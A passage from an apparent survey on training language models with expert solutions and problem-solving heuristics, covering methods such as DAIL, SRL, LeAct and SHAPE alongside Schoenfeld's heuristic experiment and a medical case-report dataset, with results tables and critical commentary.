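| None | 9.8% / 51.7% | 4.1% / 41.0% | 6.8% / 33.5% |
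| GRPO on the 417 problems | 9.0% / 53.3% | 4.2% / 40.0% | 7.7% / 32.8% |
| The same, then GRPO with hints (NuRL) | 11.0% / 46.7% | 3.3% / 36.0% | 8.0% / 30.8% |
| GRPO on over 40,000 other problems | 12.0% / 41.7% | 4.9% / 27.0% | 7.7% / 27.8% |
| DAIL on the 417 problems | 8.8% / 63.3% | 4.3% / 46.0% | 6.4% / 37.8% |

DAIL had the best pass@128 on all three tests. On AIME, the model found a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems within 128 attempts, up from 31. But its pass@1 fell on two of the three tests and barely changed on the third, and on AIME it beat the untrained model only when given at least eight attempts. The trained model solves more problems but less reliably, which doesn't help someone who asks only once. Mendes and colleagues argue that pass@1 on problems this hard is only about 5% in any case, so a model is useful mainly when it can try many times. Their argument holds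 where a dependable checker is available to identify the correct answers.

Two simpler ways of training on the same problems made the model worse. One was SFT on the human solutions, which contain the expert's steps but in the wrong kind of text. The other was STaR rationalization, in which the model sees only the final answer and writes an explanation for it. This produces the right kind of text but without the expert's steps. Models trained with the ordinary SFT loss, on either the human or the expanded solutions, did best on the training problems but badly on new ones, as one would expect if they had learned the shortcuts.

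Most of the benefit seems to come from the expansion. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 problems, pass@128 rose from 41% to 44% when the student only imitated the teacher, and to 46% with the contrastive term, a further gain of two problems.

The main claim for the Qwen3 models, which trained on the olympiad proofs, is that they did about as well as the untrained versions with half as many tokens. The paper's headline figure is a pass@128 gain of "up to 31%" across both model families. The researchers stopped Qwen3 after 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer, which is very early for a model that can write tens of thousands, so the tests don't show whether DAIL still helps when the model has room to finish. These figures replace those in the first version of the paper, where more than 10% of the responses contained no readable answer. The current version prompts the model for a readable answer.

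Results outside mathematics were mixed. DAIL improved both pass@1 and pass@128 on two grid puzzles, though GRPO had a far higher pass@1 on one of them (43.5% against 20.6%). DAIL left the total score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, at 0.16. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3's pass@1 with 4,096 tokens fell from 55.1% to 54.7% after training. Its pass@128 rose from 93.4% to 96.0%, but those questions are multiple choice, so a model can reach almost 100% in 128 attempts by guessing.

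DAIL also needs a model that can follow the expert's solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker in mathematics, did not improve. A stronger model, where one is available, may be a better source of solutions than a human expert. Training on the same number of tokens per example from Qwen3-235B gave a pass@128 of 55% with a 4,096-token limit, compared with 49% for DAIL. DAIL is best suited to problems that people can solve and no model can, but the problems in these experiments only had to be too hard for one 7B model.

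### Rewarding one step at a time

Deng and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose a different method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL). The model writes its own next step and is rewarded for how closely that step resembles the expert's. It never trains on the words of a solution. The expert demonstrations came from AI models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for programming, so the study doesn't provide direct evidence about human solutions.

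DeepSeek-R1's final write-ups come in numbered steps, and Deng and colleagues treat each step as an action. Suppose the demonstration for the equation has three steps: first, square both sides to get x² − x − 6 = 0; second, solve the quadratic, "so x = 3"; third, state the answer. In one exercise, the student receives the problem and the first step, and can reason privately at any length before writing its own second step. A solution with N steps gives N − 1 such exercises.

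The reward comes from a standard text-comparison routine in the Python programming language:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the total length of the passages they share. The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0 for nothing in common, and −1 if the output is in the wrong format. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Because nearly every attempt gets some credit, the rewards within a group differ even when no attempt would have led to the right answer. The researchers filter out exercises whose rewards hardly differ, since these provide little signal.

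Counting words and symbols, these are the rewards for three possible versions of the second step:

| The student's step | M | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| so x = 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 |
| so x = −2 | 3 | 8 | 0.75 |
| so x = 3 or −2 but −2 fails | 4 | 13 | 0.62 |

The student that writes out the missing check gets the lowest reward, below the one that picks the wrong root. In longer steps, a single wrong number would lower the reward even less. The student can still do the check in its private reasoning, which Deng and colleagues deliberately leave unscored, and training should preserve the check there if it helps the student reach the expert's next line. But a student that privately takes the larger root without checking earns the same 1.00. DAIL adds the skipped step to the training text, whereas SRL leaves the student to find it.

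The main scores are averages of seven results on four mathematics tests, all for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the same 1,000 problems:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 16.6% |
| SFT on its final write-ups | 16.3% |
| RLVR | 24.5% |
| RLVR starting from late in the solution (R³) | 26.6% |
| Similarity reward for the whole solution at once | 25.9% |
| SRL | 26.9% |
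| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3% |

(The paper prints 27.6% for SRL, but the seven scores behind that figure average 26.9%.)

SRL clearly avoids the damage SFT did with the same demonstrations, but its advantage over the other reinforcement methods is small. Averaged over 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.5% to 13.2% on AIME 2024 but fell from 7.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2025. Comparing solutions step by step scored about one point higher than comparing them whole.

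The method did better in programming, where the actions are commands that the model sends to a computer. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 of Claude's sessions into 134,000 exercises. After training on these, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct fixed 14.8% of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, when it was told which files to repair, up from 5.8% before. SWE-Gym-7B, which another team had made from the same model by SFT, fixed 8.4%. That team used different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone.

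SRL depends on demonstrations that divide cleanly into steps, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Human solutions seldom have numbered, titled parts, so someone would have to divide them. The NVIDIA experiment, in which headings did not help with human solutions, suggests that human material may behave differently.

### Help only when every attempt fails

Other methods leave RLVR mostly unchanged and use expert solutions only when the model is stuck. *Learning Like Humans* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Expert-Guided Self-Reformulation. The model first tries a problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, it receives the expert's solution and answer and writes four solutions in its own words. These replace four of the failed attempts, and training continues as usual.

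This resembles DAIL's first stage, except that it uses an automatic check of the final answer instead of the contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues took their problems from two existing collections, s1 and DeepScaleR. Since s1's traces are model-written, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of human solutions.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much rewriting the expert solutions matters. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Throughout training, the expert solutions had the highest perplexity, while the model's rewritten versions were much closer in perplexity to what it wrote unaided. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.4% after ordinary RLVR. It scored 66.0% when the researchers put the expert's own text among its attempts, as if the model had written it, and 79.4% when they used the rewritten solutions.

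On AIME 2025, the rewritten solutions raised pass@32 from 30.0% to 46.7% (from 9 problems to 14), while ordinary RLVR lowered it to 26.7%. The expert's unaltered text also raised it, to 40.0%, despite the lower score on the MATH problems. As with DAIL, expert material expanded the range of problems the model could sometimes solve more than a pass@1 score would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model only the expert's final answer. This helped less, with 72.6% on the MATH problems, and the model sometimes reached the answer through a flawed argument. The reward cannot prevent this because it depends only on the answer. Showing the expert's steps makes a sound derivation easier to write, but the method does not check whether the model's derivation is sound.

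A hint can be smaller still. *POPE* (2026) describes training in which the model sees a short opening section of a human or other trusted solution and has to finish the problem itself. This works because the model succeeds more often, which gives RLVR successful attempts to reinforce. In a made-up example where a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, a full attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, and eight attempts contain a success about one time in five. Given the first five steps, each attempt succeeds about 17% of the time, and eight attempts contain a success about three times in four.

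The opening is only a prompt, and the model learns from its own continuation. It trains on the same problems with and without the opening, and what it learns with the opening carries over to the original problems. On a set of hard problems it had trained on, the model solved 10% more at pass@16 than with standard reinforcement learning.

R³, one of the comparison methods in Deng and colleagues' study, applies the same idea in reverse. Training starts near the end of a demonstration, where little remains to do, and moves the starting point towards the beginning. NuRL gives a general hint when ordinary attempts fail. Mendes and colleagues found that it lowered pass@128 on all three of their tests, and they suspect that the model came to rely on hints because so many of the 417 problems needed one. They also note that NuRL has done well in much larger training runs. POPE's mixture of hinted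 and unhinted versions might guard against this dependence, but testing that would require running both methods on the same problems.

### Experts that give no reasons

All of these methods need a written solution, but some experts leave only a record of their actions, like the calculator keys listed at the start. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on such records by having it invent reasons for the actions. Its experts are programs and models: a solver that computes near-optimal play in small poker games and Liar's Dice, a neural network that plays a larger poker game, and leading language models recorded stacking cubes with a simulated robot.

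In poker, good play is often a mixture, such as folding 60% of the time and calling 40%. The student, Qwen3-8B, sees the state of the game and a rough description of the expert's choice, for instance "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight explanations. Each gets a score for how much it helps the student to predict the expert's action y in the state x:

$$\Delta(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

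Here z is the explanation, and the second term measures how well the student does with its own reasoning, written without seeing the expert's choice. If the student would have given the action a probability of 0.2 and the explanation raises this to 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The method averages this score over the expert's mixture and keeps the two best explanations, provided their scores are positive. The student then trains to write the explanation followed by the expert's exact probabilities. After three such rounds, explanations that once helped may no longer qualify, because the student now does as well with its own reasoning.

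The score penalizes one kind of empty rationalization, an explanation that sounds good but would fit any move, because it does not raise the probability of the move it is meant to explain. In a test on one poker game, choosing explanations by score worked better than choosing at random.

The gains carried over to new situations. In a small poker game with card ranks that the student had never seen, the distance between its play and the solver's was 0.72, compared with 2.11 after training on actions without explanations and 2.07 after expert iteration, in which the student trains on the best of its own unaided attempts. The 0.72 is still far above the 0.037 that Yang and colleagues give for familiar cards. In the large poker game, LeAct's player beat the one that had imitated actions alone by 60 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 13 thousandths.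 On cube-stacking tasks that none of the recorded demonstrations had solved, LeAct's model put about 58% of the cubes in place, compared with 49% for the models that had made the demonstrations. On the tasks it had trained on, it had the worst score of all the methods for a single attempt and scored highest only when the best of many attempts counted.

Yang and colleagues present LeAct as a source of reasoning data that needs neither human annotators nor a stronger language model. But Qwen3-8B did not know the games well enough to begin, so a leading language model wrote the first set of explanations. The method also can't be said to recover the expert's reasoning, because a poker solver has no reasons in words. Instead, it selects explanations that are useful to the particular model being trained. Human experts do have reasons, including some they can't state, and LeAct could in principle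 be used on their moves or decisions, but the experiments didn't try this.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

Developers who have both expert traces and checkable problems must still decide how to combine them. They can run SFT first and then RLVR, or mix expert traces into RLVR. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using up to 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the expert was again a model.

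Reinforcement learning alone scored higher than SFT at first, quickly bringing the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to about 71.5 points on a set of mathematics tests before levelling off. Ding and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited computing power it would have reached only 74.3, and LUFFY, a method that mixes in expert traces, only 72.7. SFT was slower but reached 76.9, and reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score to 78.1.

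The best time to switch from SFT to reinforcement learning was when SFT had stopped reducing the loss on traces held back from training. Switching after a tenth of that computation lowered the estimated ceiling from 84.0 to 80.7. Reinforcement learning also achieved much less if it began after the loss on the held-back traces had risen 10% from its lowest point. The lowest loss reached with a dataset predicted the eventual ceiling well (a correlation of −0.92), so developers can compare datasets before running reinforcement learning.

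Results from a weaker model show why SFT comes before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.1 at first and only 3.0 after reinforcement learning alone, because it had almost no successes to learn from. SFT on all the traces raised its score to 67.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.4. With SFT on just 1,000 traces, it scored 25.0 after both stages. Ding and colleagues conclude that "less is more", the lesson many drew from s1 and LIMO, does not hold when reinforcement learning follows SFT.

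Deng and colleagues found the opposite about the order. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's write-ups followed by RLVR scored 17.4%, well below RLVR alone. The amount of data is one difference between the studies, but it can't be the only one, since 1,000 traces were enough to take Ding and colleagues' Qwen model to 74.1. Deng and colleagues started from a model that had already been through assistant training, which SFT can undo, and in that run they used short write-ups instead of full traces. Their tests were also harder, as 1,317 of the 2,157 problems in Ding and colleagues' tests are grade-school problems from GSM8K. Doing SFT first looks sensible for a base model with a large supply of long traces, but unwise for an assistant model with a small set of finished solutions.

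Datasets of human expert solutions are usually small. Mendes and colleagues note that a single solution can cost $1,000 or more, and they worked with sets of 417 and 669. Ding and colleagues' smallest dataset was larger than either of these, and they leave open whether their findings hold for human-written traces.

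## Can general problem-solving strategies be taught to a model?

An expert's worked solution is expensive and covers only one problem. A heuristic such as "try a simpler version first" takes almost no effort to write down and applies to thousands of problems, but the solver still has to do nearly all of the work.

In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya gives students questions to ask themselves, such as "What is the unknown?" and "Can you check the result?", along with methods such as working backward and trying special cases. College textbooks later offered similar lists. Schoenfeld (1979) pointed out in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* that these textbooks reported no research on problem solving, and then ran his own experiment.

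### Teaching heuristics to students

Schoenfeld recruited seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley and picked four at random to learn five strategies: draw a diagram, look for an inductive argument when the problem contains a whole number n, argue by contradiction, try a similar problem with fewer variables, and set subgoals. Over two weeks, all seven students worked on the same 20 practice problems and saw the same solutions. The four practised one strategy per session and also saw notes beside each solution marking where it used a strategy. The other three worked on the problems in mixed order, without the notes.

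Each student took a test of five problems before the practice and another afterwards. The four who had learned the strategies went from solving 2, 0, 2 and 0 problems to solving 5, 2, 4 and 2. The other three went from 2, 1 and 2 to 2, 2 and 1. Each of the four improved more than any of the other three, which would happen by chance one time in 35.

One test problem was to prove, for positive numbers p, q, r and s, that

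$$\frac{(p^2+1)(q^2+1)(r^2+1)(s^2+1)}{pqrs} \ge 16$$

The left side is a product of four expressions of the form (x² + 1)/x. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 is at least 2x, so each expression is at least 2 and the product is at least 16. Three of the four trained students found this proof by reducing the number of variables. Of the three other students, two got stuck in algebra with all four variables. The third worked out the strategy for herself from the practice problems but didn't quite finish the proof.

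The students without the notes did worse still with induction. None of them solved the test problem that called for it, or even tried small values of n, although they had seen four solutions by induction and could later recite some of the practice problems almost word for word. A model trained on worked solutions is in much the same position, because the solutions use the strategy without identifying it.

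The results also show how hard it is to teach when to use a strategy. One trained student knew the fewer-variables strategy well, but she started on the inequality with algebra and looked at her list of strategies only when Schoenfeld gave his five-minute reminder. He thought the students would not have solved several of the problems without these reminders. The trained students also had the list in front of them throughout the final test, so the experiment measured the combined effect of teaching and prompting. Although the test problems were of the same five types as the practice problems, the students gained no clear benefit from the lessons on contradiction and subgoals. Schoenfeld concluded that "subgoals" was a convenient name for many different skills.

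### Four behaviours and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and went through the same training, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

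Before training, Qwen already showed four behaviours that Llama rarely did. In this game they might look like this:

- Backward chaining: "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8 from 25, 30 and 3."
- Subgoal setting: "First, make 5 from 30 and 25."
- Verification: "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, so that works."
- Backtracking: "30 × 4 is 120, which is far too big. Try something else."

Gandhi and colleagues chose these behaviours because skilled human problem solvers show them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training examples, which were Countdown solutions that displayed particular behaviours. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on these solutions, a step they call priming. After reinforcement learning, the primed Llama did as well as Qwen. Llama primed with filler text of the same length scored 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone did not explain the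 gain.

Priming with wrong solutions worked as well as priming with correct ones, provided the wrong solutions showed the same behaviours. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that wrong final answers in training data do little harm. The priming experiment also had a second stage, which rewarded only correct answers and could correct mistakes the model had picked up from the examples.

After a model had learned all four behaviours from examples, reinforcement learning made it verify and backtrack more, but set fewer subgoals and work backward less. Countdown is largely trial and error, so this doesn't show that working backward is a poor strategy elsewhere.

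Another part of the study started from web pages instead of examples written for the purpose. A sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text showed little verification or backtracking, as one would expect of finished write-ups. The researchers selected pages that showed the four behaviours, had a Qwen model rewrite them as a question, a line of thought and an answer, and continued Llama's original training on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again did about as well as Qwen. It improved little when trained instead on pages without the behaviours, rewritten by the same model in the same format. Since people write much of the mathematics on the web, this suggests that a model can learn these behaviours from human text that another model has selected and reworked.

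Other researchers have adopted the four behaviours as standard labels. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) cites two more studies that use them, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) includes instructions for a model that sorts reasoning steps into such categories. The boundaries between categories need careful definition. For example, the instructions count rewriting an expression as forward reasoning, and working out from the goal what a variable must satisfy as backward chaining.

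### Eleven families of heuristics

The four labels don't distinguish between mathematical ideas, since dividing a problem into cases and drawing an extra line in a diagram can both count as setting a subgoal. In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) use a finer description, sorting heuristics from research on mathematics education into eleven families, nine of which they trace to headings in Pólya's book. The examples below use the equation √(x + 6) = x and do not come from the study.

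| Family | Pólya's heading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the representation | – | Sketch y = √(x + 6) and y = x |
| Reinterpret an object | – | See x as the output of a square root, so never negative |
| Introduce symbols or structures | Notation | Let u = √(x + 6) |
| Restate the goal | What is the unknown? | Find a non-negative x whose square is x + 6 |
| Simplify temporarily | If you cannot solve the proposed problem | Solve √x = x first |
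| Divide into cases | Decomposing and recombining | Take negative and non-negative x separately |
| Argue by contradiction | Reductio ad absurdum | If x were negative, a square root would be negative |
| Draw on known mathematics | Do you know a related problem? | Use the quadratic formula |
| Explore examples or symmetry | Specialization | Try x = 1, 2 and 3 |
| Work backward | Working backwards | For x to be a whole number, x + 6 must be a perfect square |
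| Check and look back | Can you check the result? | Put −2 into the equation and reject it |

Their system, SHAPE, uses a language model to divide a reasoning trace into passages and label each passage with every family it uses. Routine calculation gets a separate label. To test the system, four of the researchers, one a specialist in mathematics education, labelled 1,598 passages from 48 traces by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. In one passage, the model tried a counting method on small ranges of numbers. The researchers disagreed about whether this was exploring examples, simplifying or checking, so they kept all three labels.

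The best automatic annotator, Grok-4.1-Fast, matched the human labels with an F1 score of 77%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 70%. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that humans also gave with the share of human labels that the model found. Their chance-corrected scores were higher, at 0.91 and 0.89, but these also count agreement that a family is absent, and most families are absent from most passages. The labels are therefore more trustworthy as averages over many traces than as descriptions of any one passage.

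### Do models change strategy when a problem changes?

A common explanation for models' failures on altered problems is that the models reuse a memorised technique where it no longer applies. Song and colleagues used SHAPE to test this. They ran six models on MATH-Perturb, a set of 115 competition problems that each have two altered versions. Both versions change the wording very little, but only one, the hard version, requires a different method.

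For each solution, they calculated the share u of its heuristic labels that belonged to each family. They then compared the shares for the original problem with those for an altered version, v, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(u, v) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12 (u + v)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for two identical mixtures of strategies and 1 for two that share no strategies. All six models changed their mixture more on the hard versions than on the simple ones, even though they solved fewer of the hard ones. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 94% on the simple versions to 84% on the hard ones, while the divergence from the original rose from 0.043 to 0.066.

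That difference is statistically significant but not large. If a model used two strategies equally often, a divergence of 0.043 would mean a shift to about 74% and 26%, and 0.066 a shift to about 79% and 21%. The gap was wider for an older 7B Qwen model, at 0.152 against 0.253. The difference also appeared in the first five passages of each solution, so it does not come only from models struggling at the end of a long attempt.

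These results are evidence against the idea that models follow the same sequence of moves on every problem. They don't show that the new moves were the right ones, and Song and colleagues accept that models may still reuse particular techniques where those techniques aren't appropriate.

### What reinforcement learning does to strategies

SHAPE also offers a way to see whether RLVR teaches a model new strategies. Song and colleagues compared correct solutions from four base models with those from the same models after reinforcement learning. They represented each solution's mixture of strategies as a point and drew a neighbourhood around each base-model point, just wide enough to reach its third-nearest base-model neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one solution from the trained model.

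Coverage was 87% to 95% for three of the pairs, so the trained models still used most of the base models' mixtures. It was 71% for Olmo-3-7B, where the trained model's solutions were concentrated in part of the base model's range. Two comparisons between unrelated base models showed coverage of only 35% and 44%. RLVR therefore seems to select among strategies a model already uses, much as it did with the behaviours in Countdown, and to add few new combinations.

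However, the eleven families are too broad to settle this question. If a model learned a theorem it had never used before, its solutions would still be labeled as drawing on known mathematics. The labels also describe only what the model writes, and Song and colleagues do not claim that the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

### Naming a heuristic during training

If reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a model already does, developers can try to widen the range of what it does. Song and colleagues tried this by changing the prompt during RLVR. Before each major step, the model had to choose one of the eleven heuristics and explain why it applied. The prompt warned against using the list as a checklist. In the comparison condition, the model only had to state its goal and subgoals before solving the problem. Both conditions used the same problems and rewarded only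 the final answer, so training didn't check whether the model followed the heuristics it named. Training used no human solutions, so the list was its only source of human expertise about problem-solving.

The researchers tested the trained models with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention heuristics or planning. Avg@16, the average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem, is an estimate of pass@1. These are the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

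| Model | Before this training | Planning only | Planning with named heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.9% | 42.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.0% | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

Naming heuristics raised Avg@16 by 1.1 to 7.0 percentage points compared with planning alone, and pass@16 by 0.4 to 2.4 points. But the 7-point gain came from the DeepSeek model, which planning-only training had made worse, and the gain over the same model before training was 2.9 points. The decline may have occurred because training cut off responses at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that had learned to write long traces.

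Results also varied widely between training runs. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds. For Qwen3.5-4B, the planning-only scores on the three MATH-Perturb sets had standard deviations of 9 to 12 points, far more than the average gain of 1.4 points. Naming heuristics beat planning alone in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, but the five results for each model come from the same three runs, so the 15 comparisons are not independent.

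The runs with named heuristics were more consistent, with a smaller standard deviation in 12 of the 15 combinations. Steadier training may be a more important benefit than the higher average, though three runs are too few to measure consistency well. The study also doesn't compare these runs with ordinary RLVR, in which the model solves problems without a required plan. Naming heuristics might improve on ordinary RLVR, or it might only offset the harm a rigid planning format can do.

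One problem shows the difference the researchers hoped to produce. Someone picks three different whole numbers from 1 to 6 at random. What is the probability that they can be the side lengths of a triangle? There are 20 possible sets, and a set works only if the two smaller numbers add up to more than the largest.

After planning-only training, Qwen3.5-4B checked all 20 sets one at a time. It accepted 2, 3 and 5, although 2 + 3 is only equal to 5, and gave the answer 8/20. After training with named heuristics, the model counted the sets that fail and divided them into cases by their largest number:

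| Largest number | Pairs that fail with it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1+2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1+2, 1+3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 2+3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 1+5, 2+3, 2+4 | 6 |

Thirteen sets fail, so seven work and the probability is 7/20. Dividing the sets into cases made the count easier to organise. But checking all 20 sets would also have given 7/20 if not for the one slip, and dividing into cases still depends on recognising that 2 + 3 is not more than 5. One pair of solutions isn't enough to conclude that the strategy prevented the mistake.

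*LLaMaPolya* (2026), by Unggi Lee and colleagues, uses Pólya's approach to problem solving more directly in training, through instruction tuning (SFT on instructions paired with suitable responses). Song and colleagues cite it as an example of using Pólya's ideas for tutoring and evaluation.

### Strategies a model can carry out

A correct and relevant strategy may not help a particular model. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving models strategies as hints at test time. The models were not trained on the strategies, so the results show which strategies a model can follow when given them, but not whether it can learn them.

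They collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. A language model extracted three to five strategies from each solution, such as "Apply inclusion-exclusion to count overlapping cases", and a program sorted these into 30 types. The researchers then gave two small reasoning models a problem and one strategy at a time. They define the executability of a strategy s on a problem x as

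$$U(s \mid x; m, \pi) = P(\text{success} \mid x, s, m, \pi)$$

where m is the model and π is the fixed prompt and settings. This is a success rate, not an improvement over working without a hint, so every strategy scores well on an easy problem. It is still a sensible way to rank different strategies for the same problem.

To estimate it, they let the model try three times and calculated (successes + 1)/5. Two successes out of three give 0.6. The adjustment keeps three lucky attempts from counting as certainty. (The paper also sets 0.1 as the cut-off for an unsuccessful strategy when training part of the selection system. With three attempts the lowest possible score is 0.2, so the procedure can't have worked exactly as described.)

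How often a strategy appeared in solutions was a poor guide to how well it worked as a hint. Whether the strategy came from a person or a model also mattered, because the two can express the same type of strategy differently.

| | Human solutions | Model solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies used more often | Extra lines in diagrams, symmetry, angle relations, invariants | Algebraic manipulation, coordinates, equations |
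| Types that worked better as hints from this source | Similar and congruent triangles, prime factorisation | Division into cases, setting up coordinates |
| Errors that the hints mainly reduced | Missing the structure of the problem | Slips in algebra |

Human strategies helped most in geometry and combinatorics. Liang and colleagues suggest that these strategies work well when a change of viewpoint makes the problem much easier, and less well when success depends on many explicit steps. A person may need only a hint to look for similar triangles, but a small model may identify the idea and still fail to carry it out.

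### Choosing strategies for a new problem

Liang and colleagues used these results to design a method called Selective Strategy Retrieval. For each new problem, it gathers strategies of the types that best fit the problem, strategies that worked on the five most similar training problems, and strategies found by searching for related text. A small statistical model estimates how likely each candidate is to help, and up to five go into the prompt. The reasoning model then writes one solution.

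On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% without hints, 69.3% with strategy hints from model solutions, 70.7% with hints from human solutions and 74.0% with the selected mixture. Each score covers 150 attempts (30 problems, five runs each), so the mixture produced ten more correct answers than no hints, and hints from human solutions produced only two more than hints from model solutions. Choosing hints by similarity of meaning gave 68.0%, barely better than no hints, which supports the claim that relevance is not enough. The paper's headline gain of 13 points comes from its tests of two closed models, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, although the abstract describes it as a gain for compact models.

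Tree-of-Thoughts, which has the model propose and compare several partial solutions, sometimes did slightly better than the selected hints. With Qwen3-14B, it scored 75.0% against 74.7% on AIME 2025, and 15.9% against 14.7% on a harder set called Apex. But it used about 36,000 tokens per problem on average, compared with 14,000 for the hints.

Some hints were also far from general. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest n above 2013 that can be written as a sum of powers of 2 in an odd number of ordered ways. The model received a hint from a human solution that this often happens when n is one less than a power of 2. The first number of that form above 2013 is 2047, which is the answer. The researchers removed only problems with identical text from their collection, so a reworded copy of a test problem could have supplied a hint like this. This is less of a concern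 for the AIME 2025 results because both source collections date from 2024.

The mismatch between common and usable strategies is smaller in stronger models but doesn't disappear. Liang and colleagues' measure of it fell from 0.238 for a 7B model to 0.173 for GPT-5.1. Functional equations and geometric constructions remained among the worst areas. Liang and colleagues suggest that executability could guide the choice of training material, but they don't test this. It's unclear whether training should leave out strategies that a model can't follow or give it practice with them.

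### Supplying a procedure when it is needed

A prompt can also include a whole written procedure. Developers do this with agent skills, which are instruction files that an AI agent loads when a task calls for them. Lin and colleagues' expert-system prompt is a research method that works on a similar principle. They tested it on the two rule-inference tasks and on the Game of 24, which is similar to Countdown and asks the player to combine four numbers to make 24. On the Game of 24, they report accuracy competitive with a version of Tree-of-Thoughts while generating far fewer tokens. On the rule-inference tasks, the procedure helped even a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

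Supplying a procedure at run time has practical advantages over training. A person can read the procedure, correct it, and use it with another model the same day. But someone, or some program, must choose the right procedure for each problem, as the selection system does in Liang and colleagues' method. Training like Song and colleagues' aims to make the model choose for itself, even when the prompt contains no list of heuristics. Schoenfeld's students had both training and a list, and still needed reminding to look at the list. Neither of the two 2026 studies compares training with run-time hints on the same model and problems, so they don't show which makes better use of a set of heuristics.

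## What has expert training achieved in medicine, law and other professions?

In mathematics, a correct answer is often enough, and a program can check it. In many professions, people also have to justify the answer by an accepted method. Law students learn to identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and then conclude. A financial analyst who values a company by its future cash flows has to show the forecasts and the discount rate. A doctor lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (the differential diagnosis) and looks for findings that rule each one in or out. Medicine is a useful test of whether the results from mathematics carry over, because doctors have published their reasoning about many thousands of individual patients.

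### Learning from published cases

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset from case reports, which are articles about the diagnosis and treatment of particular patients. It started with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". OpenAI's o4-mini divided each report into three parts: what the doctors knew before they considered possible diagnoses, their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, and the final diagnosis. Each reason came with a supporting quotation. After o4-mini graded the reports and a Google model checked the extracts against the originals, 14,489 cases remained. The researchers used 13,092 for training and 897 for testing.

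Four doctors reviewed 100 of the extracts. They found no invented details in 98% and judged the reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%. In 92%, they agreed that the diagnosis was faithful to the article and that a reader could reasonably infer it from the information given.

Doctors supplied the reasons, and the model about to be trained turned each list into a continuous trace. It was instructed to use every point, keep the original wording where possible and add nothing, so any gaps in the doctors' account stay in the training text. In DAIL, a copy of the student also rewrites the expert's material, but does so to fill in the missing steps.

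Some of those gaps are serious. In the one case that Wu and colleagues print in full, a woman has a small breast tumour, and a needle biopsy shows an early form of ductal cancer. The final diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a much rarer cancer. The doctors justify this diagnosis by how the tumour cells are arranged and how they react to a stain, but the information given to the model includes neither. A model trained on this example practises reaching a diagnosis from evidence it hasn't seen.

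Wu and colleagues measured accuracy as pass@1 and pass@10, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each diagnosis matched the published one. (They call these 1-shot and 10-shot accuracy, but the numbers refer to attempts, not to examples in the prompt.) They also measured reasoning recall, the average share of the doctors' reasons that appear in the model's trace:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|R_i \cap T_i|}{|R_i|}$$

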